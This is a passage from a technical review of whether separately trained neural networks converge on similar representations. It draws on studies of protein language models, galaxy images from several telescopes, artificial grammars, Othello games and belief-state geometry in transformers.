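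Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, reached a more negative conclusion. They built whole trees from distances between embeddings and compared them with reference trees from the TreeBase and TreeFam collections. Their score measures how much the groupings in two trees differ, from 0 for identical trees to 1 for trees with no groupings in common. As a simple baseline, they used Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ.

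| Method | Error on TreeBase | Error on TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence alignment and standard tree-building | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Phyla, a model trained on evolutionary distances | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| ESM-3, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| ProGen2, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.68 |
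| ProGen2, 6.4 billion parameters | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Every ordinary protein language model did worse than Hamming distance on TreeBase, but most did better on TreeFam, so the evidence is more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

The two studies are also compatible. A correlation over all pairs of proteins depends heavily on the broad divisions in a family, which the models capture fairly well, but an exact tree depends on many fine distinctions between near relatives, which they capture badly. Ektefaie and colleagues also used whole embeddings, while Tule and colleagues found that a small share of the neurons matched the trees best.

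Descent is thus part of what the models represent, but probably not all of it. If better models became more alike mainly by learning family trees, one might expect larger models to reconstruct the trees more accurately. But in Ektefaie and colleagues' tests, the larger version of ESM-2, ESM C or ProGen2 never did better than the smaller one. *From Likelihood to Fitness* (Pugh et al., 2025) corrected likelihoods for descent and uneven sampling without retraining the models. Predictions of the effects of mutations improved, and the largest models became the most accurate, which suggests that the models already contained information about function that the effects of ancestry had partly hidden.

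A simple calculation could show how much of the agreement between two models comes from the tree. Suppose each model's distances correlate at 0.6 with the tree distances. If the models had only the tree in common, their distances would correlate with each other at about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A clearly higher correlation would mean that they share something else, which might be folding but could also be a bias in their common database.

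### Separating descent from folding

Training models on separate branches of life, such as one on bacteria and another on animals and plants, would remove some of the shared ancestry between their datasets. But bacteria and animals inherited some protein families from a common ancestor, so each family would still have to appear in only one dataset.

Researchers have run a version of this test with much simpler models called substitution models, which are tables of how readily each amino acid replaces another over evolutionary time. *The Structure of Evolutionary Model Space for Proteins* (2023) compares tables fitted separately to different branches of life. Grouping the tables by similarity gave a diagram that resembled the tree of life. The tables for bacteria grouped almost entirely separately from those for the other two main divisions, archaea and eukaryotes. So even when a model has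 only a few hundred adjustable numbers, what it learns about proteins depends partly on the branch of life it is fitted to.

*Large-Scale Analyses of Site-Specific Evolutionary Rates across Eukaryote Proteomes* (2018) reports that the relationship between a position's structural role in a protein and how fast it evolves was broadly the same in several lineages analyzed separately, including animals and plants. Neural networks trained on separate lineages might likewise agree about structure but disagree about which amino acids are common.

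The openly released version of ESM-3 allows a partial test with a neural network, because its developers left viral sequences out of its training data. It still had a nativeness axis like those of ESM-2 and ESM C, with viral proteins between cellular and random ones. A network therefore doesn't need viral examples to place viral proteins there. But all three models learned from the same cellular proteins, so the result provides little evidence about whether models trained on separate data would learn the same representation.

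Unrelated proteins with the same fold provide a more direct test, since models could place them together because of shared physics but not because of shared descent. CATH, a database that classifies protein shapes, groups proteins by fold and then divides each fold into superfamilies, whose members show signs of common ancestry. Two proteins with the same fold but from different superfamilies are good candidates, although they may still be very distant relatives that have lost all visible signs of common ancestry.

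Yanai and colleagues measured distances between embeddings at each level of this classification. Proteins were generally further apart when they shared only a broader category, but those from different superfamilies were still closer together if they shared a fold. The researchers' own model, trained on sequences paired with structures, identified folds from sequence more accurately than ESM-2. Training a model to fill in blanks therefore seems to miss some of the information about shape that a sequence contains. These tests examine one model at a time. To test convergence, researchers would have to check whether separately trained models agree about which unrelated proteins are alike.

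Yanai and colleagues' data also include pairs of proteins with similar sequences but different folds. A model that mainly represents descent should place the two proteins close together, while one that mainly represents shape should place them far apart.

Designed proteins have no natural ancestors, so using them as test inputs could eliminate descent as a factor. Scientists already score designed proteins with protein language models. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes using ESM-1v, an earlier ESM model, to judge designs that have no known relatives. This scoring does not compare the models' representations.

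Designed proteins also reintroduce human influence. Many come from neural networks trained on natural proteins, and these tools bias the designs. ProteinMPNN, for example, tends to put too much lysine and glutamate on protein surfaces. Two models might therefore group designs by the tool that made them. A fair test would use designs from several tools, including some that rely on physical calculations, and keep only those shown in the laboratory to fold as intended. It would also include scrambled versions with the same amino acids. If models with separate training data agreed in grouping the working designs by fold, regardless of tool, but did not agree on the scrambled versions, neither common ancestry among the test proteins nor amino-acid composition could explain the agreement.

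## Galaxies

Galaxies are useful for this test partly because their similarities, unlike those among proteins, don't come from common ancestry. Several telescopes have recorded the same galaxies in different kinds of light, so researchers can compare representations that come from separate measurements of one object. Astronomers have also estimated physical quantities for many of these galaxies, which provides an outside check on what the representations have in common.

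Three studies use galaxies in this way. *The Platonic Universe* has two versions with different conclusions, one by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues (2025) and a much larger one by Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2026). *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* tests whether a physical predictor still works when moved from one telescope's images to another's. *Gestalt* (Smith and Sourav, 2026) combines 22 networks into one. The three studies share an author, Michael Smith, and many of the same networks and galaxies, so they do not independently confirm one another.

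### One galaxy, several telescopes

All three studies use images from Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a camera on the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, and from the ground-based Legacy Survey. They also use images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), which records infrared light and reveals dusty stars that HSC can't detect. Two of the studies add spectra from DESI, an instrument that measures how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength.

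The outside check mainly uses three quantities. Redshift is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, and it is higher for more distant galaxies. Stellar mass is the total mass of a galaxy's stars. The specific star-formation rate is the rate at which a galaxy forms new stars, divided by its stellar mass. Borrell and colleagues argue that the success of astrophysics is evidence that there is a compact description of galaxies that doesn't depend on the telescope. If networks are converging on reality, they should be converging on something close to the quantities astronomers already use.

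These quantities also depend on human choices. For example, astronomers estimate stellar mass by fitting a model of starlight to a galaxy's brightness. Zhao and Ting (2026), in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, warn that such labels are limited by the original instrument and the physical model used to derive them. But the networks in these studies did not learn from the labels, so errors in the labels can't explain why the networks agree.

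How the images were prepared could matter more. Most of the networks accept only ordinary colour photographs, so the researchers assigned three of each telescope's filters to the red, green and blue channels. Light with a wavelength of about 0.9 micrometres appears red in the HSC images and blue in the JWST images.

### From model size to physics

The 2025 version of *The Platonic Universe* compared six kinds of network using neighbour overlap. One test compared different sizes of the same network on the same images. The other compared a network's embeddings of HSC images with its embeddings of JWST or Legacy Survey images of the same galaxies, or with embeddings of DESI spectra from a separate network, Specformer. Moving to the next size up raised the overlap in 14 of 18 cases in the first test and 28 of 33 in the second. The researchers interpreted this as support for the Platonic hypothesis.

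The overlaps were small, at 5% to 7% between HSC and JWST images and 0.3% to 0.6% between HSC images and DESI spectra. Shuffling the galaxies in the set with DESI spectra gave an overlap of at most 0.05%, so the overlap with spectra was still well above chance. The count of 28 out of 33 overstates the evidence somewhat, because each network is used in several comparisons.

In a result that the researchers set aside, changing the instrument was apparently enough to remove the agreement between spectra and images. They gave Specformer, which had trained only on DESI spectra, spectra from an older survey called SDSS, converted to DESI's wavelengths. The overlap with HSC images was 0.34% to 0.50%, similar to the DESI result, but there were only 2,320 galaxies with SDSS spectra, compared with 18,600 with DESI spectra. The shuffled scores imply about ten neighbours per galaxy, so chance would be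 about 0.43% for SDSS and 0.05% for DESI. The overlap was therefore no better than chance for SDSS, but several times chance for DESI.

Borrell and colleagues' version covers eleven families of networks, with 15 million to 28 billion parameters. They correct the similarity scores for chance, add CKA as a global measure, and use linear probes to test how well each network's embeddings predict the three physical quantities. Larger networks tended to do better on the probes, with a rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 between size and performance on both JWST and HSC images.

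Networks that predicted the physical quantities better shared more neighbours with networks of other sizes in their family, with networks from other families, and across telescopes. For networks from different families, the rank correlation between probe performance and neighbour overlap was 0.455 on JWST images and 0.432 on HSC images. CKA showed no such trend, apart from a borderline one between HSC images and DESI spectra. Borrell and colleagues therefore favour the Aristotelian hypothesis over the strict Platonic one.

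They put most weight on the comparison with spectra. A spectrum is a list of brightnesses and an image is a grid of pixels, so they argue that only shared physical content could make the two networks arrange galaxies similarly. The difference in format rules out matching pixels as an explanation, but the shared content may be quite simple. DESI's range of wavelengths covers the three HSC filters, so one can calculate a galaxy's colour in the HSC image directly from its spectrum. Two networks that grouped galaxies by colour alone would place some of the same galaxies near each other. Colour is a real property of a galaxy, but networks can agree on it without modelling how galaxies work.

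### How much of the similarity is physics?

Borrell and colleagues tested whether physical information contributes to the similarity by removing the directions in each network's embeddings that best predicted the three quantities, then measuring the similarity again. Duraphe and colleagues made related changes in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, which compared one network's embeddings of HSC and JWST images.

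| Change to the embeddings | Study | Neighbour overlap | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions for redshift, mass and star formation | Borrell and colleagues | −7% | −21% |
| Remove the same number of random directions | Borrell and colleagues | +7% | 0% |
| Remove the linear effect of brightness, colour and redshift | Duraphe and colleagues | −3% | −29% |
| Remove the five strongest directions | Duraphe and colleagues | +28% | −63% |

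The physical quantities contribute to the similarity, as Borrell and colleagues conclude, but they contribute far more to CKA than to neighbour overlap, even though neighbour overlap is the measure that tracks performance on the probes. The rest of the overlap could come from galaxies' shapes, or from something less interesting that both telescopes record, such as a galaxy's orientation on the sky.

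Neighbour overlap may also understate how similar two sets of embeddings are. When Duraphe and colleagues added a little random noise to identical embeddings, CKA stayed near 1 but the overlap fell to about 0.70, so low overlaps between telescopes could partly be due to noise in the images.

### Most of the training was not on galaxies

Humans did not produce the light in these images, but the networks that process them were mostly trained on ordinary photographs. Of Borrell and colleagues' eleven model families, only AstroPT and Specformer were trained mainly on astronomical data. Four families were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with no category for galaxies, and a fifth was trained on ImageNet and videos. The other four were trained on large collections from the internet, which may include some pictures of galaxies.

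Borrell and colleagues find it remarkable that networks trained on almost no images of galaxies represent them similarly, and suggest that large networks learn patterns that apply far beyond their training data. The scarcity of galaxies in the training data rules out memorised galaxies as the main source of agreement. But networks trained on the same photographs could have learned similar responses to edges, colours and textures, and would then represent almost any new images similarly. This possibility matters because interatomic potentials agreed most closely overall on unfamiliar molecules that they predicted badly.

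The DINOv3 family shows how strongly ancestry can affect similarity. Its developers trained the smaller networks to imitate one large network, and the larger students resembled this teacher more closely without converging on a representation common to all networks. On HSC images, the overlap with the teacher rose from 25% for the smallest student to 29% for the largest, while the average overlap with networks from other families fell from 24% to 15%. On JWST images, the overlap with the teacher rose from 28% to 41%.

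The most relevant comparison for non-human data is between the two model families trained on astronomical data. AstroPT learned from Legacy Survey images and Specformer from DESI spectra, so they shared neither training examples nor an input type. When Borrell and colleagues compared HSC images with DESI spectra, the two larger AstroPT networks shared more neighbours with Specformer than any other image network did, and all three AstroPT networks had higher CKA with Specformer than the other image networks.

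| Image network | Neighbour overlap with Specformer | CKA with Specformer |
|---|---|---|
| AstroPT, 15 million parameters | 1.25% | 45.7% |
| AstroPT, 95 million parameters | 1.32% | 45.4% |
| AstroPT, 850 million parameters | 1.41% | 44.5% |
| 28 networks trained mainly on other images | 0.50% to 1.29% | 15.9% to 38.1% |

As AstroPT grew, the overlap rose and CKA fell slightly. This fits the Aristotelian hypothesis, though three sizes of one network are little evidence. The result also somewhat supports the world-driven view, because training on galaxies made the representations of two networks with different inputs more similar. However, the networks are not fully independent, because both are transformers and the same human selection affects both training sets: the DESI project chose which galaxies to observe from the Legacy Survey's images.

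The largest version of AstroPT, which trained on galaxies, predicted their physical properties about as well as the largest V-JEPA 2 network, which trained on everyday images and videos. AstroPT accounted for 45% of the variation in redshift on HSC images and 80% of the variation in stellar mass on JWST images, while V-JEPA 2 accounted for 45% and 81%. This could mean that both kinds of training lead networks to represent the same physical variables. It could also mean that a linear probe can predict redshift and stellar mass mostly from brightness, colour and size, which almost any vision network preserves.

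AstroPT's three sizes also agreed with each other unusually well. Adjacent sizes shared 36% to 40% of their neighbours on HSC images, compared with 4% to 20% in the other families. Sizes of one network usually have the same training data and design, so this agreement can't show that AstroPT found structure in the world. It does suggest that AstroPT's training constrained the arrangement of galaxies more than training on photographs did.

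### The same neighbours, but failed predictors

*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* examines every layer of 36 networks. Duraphe and colleagues paired HSC images with Legacy Survey images, DESI spectra, and two sets of JWST images, the larger from the COSMOS-Web survey. They made 139 comparisons, each between one network's embeddings of the HSC images and the embeddings of the paired data. For each comparison, they took the highest neighbour overlap at any layer and checked it against the highest overlap at any layer in each of 9,999 shuffles.

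All 139 comparisons showed statistically significant overlap, but the overlap may still be small. With 20 neighbours among the 101,619 galaxies in the Legacy Survey comparison, the overlap expected by chance is only 0.02%, so even a very small overlap can be significant. The overlap didn't rise steadily through the layers, and the last layer rarely had the highest score, so the many studies that compare only last layers may miss the strongest agreement.

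Duraphe and colleagues then tested whether embeddings of the two telescopes' images share coordinates. They used the last layers of 31 networks and 45,000 galaxies that appear in both HSC and COSMOS-Web images. For each network, they fitted a linear probe for redshift on embeddings of one telescope's images, then applied the probe without refitting to embeddings of the other telescope's images. They tested the probes on separate strips of sky and left out the adjacent strips so that nearby galaxies could not make the task easier.

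They scored the predictions with R²:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here y is a galaxy's true redshift, ŷ is the predicted redshift, and ȳ is the average redshift in the test set. A perfect predictor scores 1, one that always predicts ȳ scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

When tested on the same survey they were trained on, the probes had a mean R² of 0.503. When the researchers tested them on the other survey, every probe had an R² below 0, with a median of −1.43 and a mean of −2.98. At the median, the squared errors were 2.43 times as large as those from always guessing the average. Networks with higher neighbour overlap did no better for redshift, colour, brightness, stellar mass or specific star-formation rate.

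The embeddings can still contain information about redshift when R² is negative. For example, a transferred probe might put four galaxies in exactly the right order but predict a redshift 0.7 too high for each.

| Galaxy | True redshift | Guess the average | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 0.80 | 1.96 |
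| R² | | 0 | −1.45 |

This probe scores slightly below the real median, yet subtracting 0.7 from its predictions would make them perfect. A probe whose predictions were unrelated to redshift could get the same score. The correlation between predicted and true redshifts would distinguish the two cases.

These comparisons apply one network to two surveys, so they can't show whether separately trained networks would share coordinates. The failure is still surprising, because one might expect a single network to be the easiest case. If one network stores redshift differently for two telescopes, two separately trained networks are unlikely to store it the same way by chance.

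The researchers also tried using similarity to choose a layer. They picked the layer at which a galaxy's embedding from one telescope best identified the same galaxy in the other telescope's images, and compared it with the layer that best predicted a physical quantity. In all eight tests, which covered colour, brightness and two measures of size, the layer chosen by similarity gave worse predictions, lowering R² by between 0.06 and 3.62.

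### Why the predictors may have failed

One explanation is that the images differ in ways that would mislead almost any predictor. More distant galaxies look redder in certain filters, so a network can use colour to estimate redshift. But the channels represent different wavelengths in HSC and JWST images, so a rule that links redness to redshift in one set need not hold in the other, even if the network represents colour in exactly the same way for both.

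Predictors can fail after much smaller changes. In *The Domain Adaptation Problem in photometric redshift estimation*, Treyer, Ait-Ouahmed and colleagues (2025) trained a network on one deeply observed field of an HSC survey, and it lost accuracy on other fields of the same survey that had different observing conditions. Astronomers call this mismatch domain shift, and *J-PAS* (2026) describes it as widespread in astrophysics. A change in the galaxies themselves can have the same effect. *Improving Generalization and Uncertainty Quantification of Photometric Redshift Models* (2026) reports that models trained on one collection of galaxies did much worse on a more varied one, but maintained their performance when tested only on its brighter galaxies.

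Treyer and colleagues repaired their network without using redshift labels from the other fields. They trained it to predict redshift while also making its embeddings from different fields indistinguishable to a second network. The repaired network gave accurate redshifts in all the fields, so the images already contained the information. But the network had to be trained to ignore the differences between fields, because learning to predict redshift well in one field had not taught it to do so.

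Duraphe and colleagues found something similar for images and spectra. They fitted a linear map that placed HSC images and DESI spectra in a shared 64-dimensional space, then tested whether they could use a galaxy's image to find its spectrum among galaxies not used in the fitting. The average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match was 0.038, which is low but about 17 times what random ranking would give for a test set of that size. The images and spectra therefore share some information that shows up only after fitting.

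Zhao and Ting, who were not involved in the three studies, conclude from the wider literature that clear cases of transfer between instruments are still rare in astronomy. They note that a representation transfers more easily if it discards everything about the telescope, but astronomers may need that information to model noise or to work out which galaxies a survey missed. Training a network to reconstruct images encourages it to keep information about both the galaxy and the telescope. Training on matched observations from two instruments would instead encourage it to keep what the observations have in common.

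The predictors' failure is strong evidence that the two sets of embeddings don't share coordinates without being aligned first. It is only weak evidence against the idea that models learn abstractions from the structure of the world, because both sets may encode redshift in different coordinates. Refitting the probe on the second telescope's embeddings would be a fairer test of that idea.

### Does similarity grow with model size?

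The 2025 version of *The Platonic Universe* reports that larger networks have more similar representations, but Duraphe and colleagues found no such effect a year later. After they controlled for embedding width, survey and model family, the effect of size on the highest overlap at any layer was slightly negative and consistent with zero. The effect in the last layer was more negative, but still uncertain once they allowed for differences between model families.

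Borrell and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of networks explains part of the disagreement. When they compared HSC with the other instruments, moving to the next larger network in a family raised the overlap in 38 of 63 cases (60%), compared with 85% in the 2025 version. Many of the exceptions came from DINOv3 and PaliGemma, which were not in the first version. Without them, the overlap rose in 32 of 42 cases (76%).

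The number of parameters can be misleading, as it is for PaliGemma, a model that handles both images and text. Its three versions have an image-processing part of the same size, and only the language part grows. Borrell and colleagues fitted probes to each layer and recovered less and less physical information through the layers of the language part. The largest version, with 28 billion parameters, predicted all three quantities less well than the smallest on both telescopes' images.

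The statistical adjustment may explain more of the disagreement. Larger networks usually have wider embeddings, and in Duraphe and colleagues' analysis wider embeddings correlated with higher overlap. If size increases similarity partly through width, adjusting for width removes part of the effect they were looking for. Performance on physical tasks is a better guide than size, since the world-driven view predicts that networks become more alike as they become more accurate.

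### Combining 22 networks

Smith and Sourav asked whether the agreement between networks is useful. They passed the same galaxy images through 22 networks from eight families, including the three sizes of AstroPT. They whitened each network's embeddings, which means they rotated them onto their main directions and rescaled every direction to the same variance. They then joined the 22 whitened embeddings of each galaxy into one list and kept the 1,024 directions along which these lists varied most.

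The combined embedding, Gestalt, beat every individual network on 19 of 21 measures. On HSC images, its R² for redshift was 0.518, compared with 0.453 for the best single network, the largest AstroPT. For stellar mass on JWST images, it reached 0.848, compared with 0.810. A version of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, did better on the other two, one of which was sorting galaxies by shape.

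Smith and Sourav suggest that each network gives a noisy view of a common structure, and that combining networks reduces the noise. Suppose four networks each encode the same physical quantity plus independent random error whose variance equals that of the quantity. One network would give an R² of 0.5. Averaging all four cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises R² to 0.8.

Networks whose representations share no information could also improve when combined. Suppose a galaxy's mass depended equally on its colour and its size, and colour and size were unrelated. A network that represented only colour would predict mass with an R² of 0.5, and so would one that represented only size. Combined, they would reach an R² of 1. The improvement alone therefore can't show which case is closer to the truth.

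Smith and Sourav's other results don't settle the question either. The average R² over six measures rose from 0.501 with two networks to 0.589 with eight and 0.615 with all 22, and choosing one network from each family worked better than choosing at random. Mixing families would help if the networks share a structure, because networks from different families probably make less similar errors, but it would also help if they don't share one, because such networks probably hold more varied information.

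How Gestalt selects directions gives some evidence of a common structure. After whitening, a pattern that appears in all 22 networks has 22 times the variance of a pattern that appears in only one. The joined lists have about 30,000 entries, so keeping 1,024 directions favours patterns that recur. Gestalt also beat a simpler method that joined the embeddings without this whitening and scored 0.482 for redshift on HSC images. But the simpler method also beat the best single network, and nearly half of the improvement on that measure came without whitening. A pattern could also recur because it appears in three sizes of the same network, or because several families were trained on the same photographs.

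In all 22 networks, the directions that predict redshift and stellar mass on HSC images point partly away from each other, while in Gestalt they point partly the same way. This difference seems at first to count against a common structure. Smith and Sourav regard Gestalt's arrangement as an improvement, because distant galaxies in the sample do tend to be more massive. That tendency arises mainly because the telescope detects only the brightest galaxies at great distances, so it is not a general law about galaxies.

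The method may have produced the reversal. In Gestalt, the entries of the embeddings are uncorrelated, so the angle between two probes' directions directly reflects how closely their predictions are correlated. In an ordinary network, the entries are correlated, and two probes can have opposed directions even when their predictions rise together. Whitening a single network and measuring the angle again would show whether combining the networks contributed to the reversal.

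Smith and Sourav also fitted Gestalt on three collections of images and applied it to a fourth, where it still performed well. They refitted the linear probes on the fourth collection, so this result doesn't conflict with the failure of the redshift predictors. The combined embedding kept useful information about galaxies from a new source, but nobody has shown that its coordinates have the same physical meaning there.

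A stricter version of the experiment could distinguish common structure from complementary errors. Researchers could keep only the directions that recur in every family and compare them with an equal number of directions found in only one. If the recurring directions predicted redshift and mass nearly as well as all of Gestalt, common structure would be the better explanation. The researchers would need to repeat the test with several networks trained on separate astronomical surveys to show that this structure comes from galaxies rather than everyday photographs.

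## Artificial languages and other rule-generated data

With data generated by known rules, researchers can check networks against the true hidden causes. For a galaxy's mass, they can only compare networks with estimates, because nobody knows the true value. Rule-generated data also lets researchers choose how much structure two datasets share and see whether the networks' agreement changes to match.

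### Two languages with the same upper grammar

Doshi and colleagues generated sentences with the random hierarchy model, a grammar whose rules a computer draws at random. Each sentence starts as a single hidden symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with two others, further rules replace each of those with two more, and the symbols at the bottom level are the visible words. The researchers made two languages that share the same rules at the upper levels but have separately drawn rules and words at the lower levels.

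The two languages have small two-level grammars. They share the upper rule, which allows the hidden form of a sentence to be XY or YX, but their lower rules differ.

| Hidden symbol | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| X | ab or ba | cd or dd |
| Y | aa or bb | cc or dc |

The sentence "abbb" in language A has the hidden form XY. Applying language B's rules to XY gives translations such as "cddc", which shares no letters with the original.

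Belief propagation finds the best possible prediction of the next letter by passing probabilities up the tree and back down. On the way up, each hidden symbol h gets a score from the scores of the two symbols below it, c₁ and c₂:

$$u(h)=\sum_{c_1,c_2}\psi(h,c_1,c_2)\,u(c_1)\,u(c_2)$$

Here ψ is 1 if the rules allow h to become c₁c₂, and 0 otherwise. At a position the reader has already seen, the actual letter scores 1 and the others score 0. At an unseen position, all letters score the same, which is ½ each when there are two letters.

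Suppose a reader of language A has seen "abb". Only X can produce the first pair, "ab". The second pair begins with b, so it could be "ba" from X or "bb" from Y, and X and Y both score 1 × ½ = ½. On the way down, the reader applies the upper rule. Because the first pair is X, the second must be Y, so the last letter must be b. A reader who knew only the lower rules would think a and b equally likely.

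A reader of language B goes through the same hidden beliefs with different letters.

| Seen in A | Seen in B | First pair | Second pair | Next letter in A | Next letter in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | X or Y, equally likely | the other one | a or b | c or d |
| ab | cd | X | Y | a or b | c or d |
| abb | cdd | X | Y | b | c |

Two networks that carry out this calculation should therefore arrange translated sentences similarly in the layers that represent X and Y, even if their training data have no words in common.

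### What the trained networks learned

The real experiment used four levels, 16 symbols per level and four rules per symbol, which gives sentences of 16 words. Only 64 of the 256 possible pairs at each level are grammatical, but one language can still produce about 17 billion sentences, so a network trained on a million of them can't rely on memorizing sentences. Doshi and colleagues trained a separate transformer, the design behind most language models, for each language to predict the next word. Each transformer had eight layers.

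They then compared the two networks on 2,048 pairs of translated sentences. With ten neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.5%. The researchers plot the scores across the layers but do not list the values. Overlap was low near the input, highest in the middle layers and lower again near the output, and information imbalance showed the same pattern. The networks were most similar when the languages shared three of the four levels and least similar when the languages shared only one.

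Belief propagation explains this pattern. With four levels, it takes three steps up and four steps down. The first steps deal with one language's words, the middle steps with hidden symbols that both languages share, and the last steps with words again. Agreement is imperfect even in the middle because a network must also retain information about the lower symbols to choose the next word. Linear maps fitted on the trained networks' layers could predict the probabilities that belief propagation computes at the corresponding steps, so the layers approximately encoded the correct probabilities in addition to resembling each other.

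Networks that trained on few sentences predicted badly and had little in common. Doshi and colleagues explain that a network learns the rules from the bottom up, so similarity appears only once it reaches the first shared level. The weak networks had the same design and training procedure as the strong ones, so design and procedure alone did not produce the similarity among the strong ones.

However, the training data were not completely separate, because in the main experiments each language-specific part of a sentence had a 10% chance of appearing in the other language. Without this mixing, the networks still became similar, but the pattern of similarity across layers fitted a shorter calculation better. It combines all the downward steps into one, so similarity peaks just before the output rather than in the middle.

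### Why shared coordinates needed mixed sentences

Doshi and colleagues also trained single networks on both languages. They fitted a linear probe to identify a shared hidden symbol from a network's activity on language A, then applied it to language B without refitting. If no training sentence mixed the languages, the probe transferred poorly however much data the network had, even though the network arranged sentences in one language much as it arranged their translations in the other. With enough mixed sentences in the training data, the probe also worked on language B.

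In the small grammar, a network that sees only pure sentences never has to combine an X from language A with a Y from language B, so it can store X in unrelated directions for the two languages without making worse predictions. A mixed sentence such as "abdc" changes this, because the network must use an X in one language to predict a Y in the other. The number of sentences required was roughly inversely proportional to the mixing rate.

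Experiments with the board game Othello support this explanation. Two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. A computer can generate millions of games by choosing legal moves at random, which removes human strategy but not the human-made rules. Networks trained only on lists of moves learn to represent the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) describes the first such experiment, in which probes had an error rate of about 26.2% on an untrained network and 1.7% on a trained one.

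Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, trained one network on random games written in two sets of arbitrary move names. A probe fitted on games in one set of names identified only 53% of squares correctly on games in the other. Accuracy rose to 82% when the two sets shared one name, and to 97% when they shared two. The shared names probably play the same role as Doshi and colleagues' mixed sentences.

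*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) scrambled the names of the moves in one version of the game. The directions that represented the squares in the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. After the rotation that best aligned them, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. With a single rotation fitted to its activity, the network could also read new games in one set of names and predict the legal moves in the other almost perfectly. The network therefore represented the two versions in nearly the same arrangement, but in different coordinates.

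Those two studies each looked inside one network at a time. Yuan and Søgaard compared separately trained models from seven families, including GPT-2, T5 and Mistral. After they fitted a map between each pair, the average cosine similarity was about 82% whether the models had trained on random games or real ones, so human choices of move seem to have made little difference. But the study reports no scores for shuffled positions, and Chawla and colleagues' baseline shows that a fitted rotation can raise the similarity of unrelated directions to 0.68. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time.

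### Beliefs about hidden states

Hidden Markov processes allow a better comparison of designs, because theory specifies what an ideal predictor should represent. Such a process moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. One example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through has to work out which step comes next.

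| Digits seen | Next step is the 0 | Next step is the 1 | Next step is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three middle columns are the observer's belief, η. After a new symbol x, the belief becomes

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

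T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. For example, the first digit is certain to be 1 if the process was at the 1, and has probability ½ of being 1 if the process was at the random digit. After a first digit of 1, the process is therefore twice as likely to have been at the 1 as at the random digit, which gives the 2/3 and 1/3 in the second row.

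With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 and found a two-dimensional slice of its 64-dimensional activity that closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence and refitted the map, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure had not created the pattern.

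The first and last rows of the table show different beliefs that predict the same next digit. A network trained only to predict the next digit could in principle treat them alike. Shai and colleagues tested this on a process with 36 possible beliefs, many of which predict the same next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² of 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). The close match required combining the activity of all the layers. The network had learned a variable it was not trained to output. Given this variable, the past and future of the sequence are independent, which is one of the two conditions for a natural latent.

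In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) extended the test to three kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and carry a running memory forward. They report essentially the same geometry of beliefs in every design. For transformers and LSTMs (one of the recurrent designs), the similarities between pairs of beliefs matched the true ones with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. Untrained networks matched poorly. One of the processes cannot be described with a finite number of ordinary hidden states, but it can be described with a single quantum bit. The networks matched the beliefs of the quantum description much better than those of an ordinary approximation.

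This is strong evidence that networks with different designs can learn to represent the same hidden variable. It doesn't show that their whole representations are similar, because the researchers fitted a separate linear map from each network to the true beliefs.

Networks that process sequences differently can also reach similar geometry. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares transformers with Mamba, a newer design that updates a running state instead of looking back at every earlier symbol. Both grouped their representations near the corners of the space of beliefs, where an observer is nearly certain of the hidden state. In Mamba, the R² of a linear predictor of the remaining uncertainty rose gradually from 0.025 in the first layer to 0.40 in the ninth.

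### The same world can produce different representations

Networks trained on the same world can still represent it differently. In Park's experiment with city coordinates, networks that learned only to answer questions about distance arranged the cities in thread-like shapes, while those that learned only about angles arranged them on a curved surface. Representations varied substantially even between networks that learned the same kind of question from different random starts. Nearly all of these networks were accurate, so good performance on one task did not determine the representation. When networks learned two or three kinds of question, the CKA between those with no kinds in common rose to about 0.85 in the later layers. Park did not calibrate this score, but the increase supports Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis.

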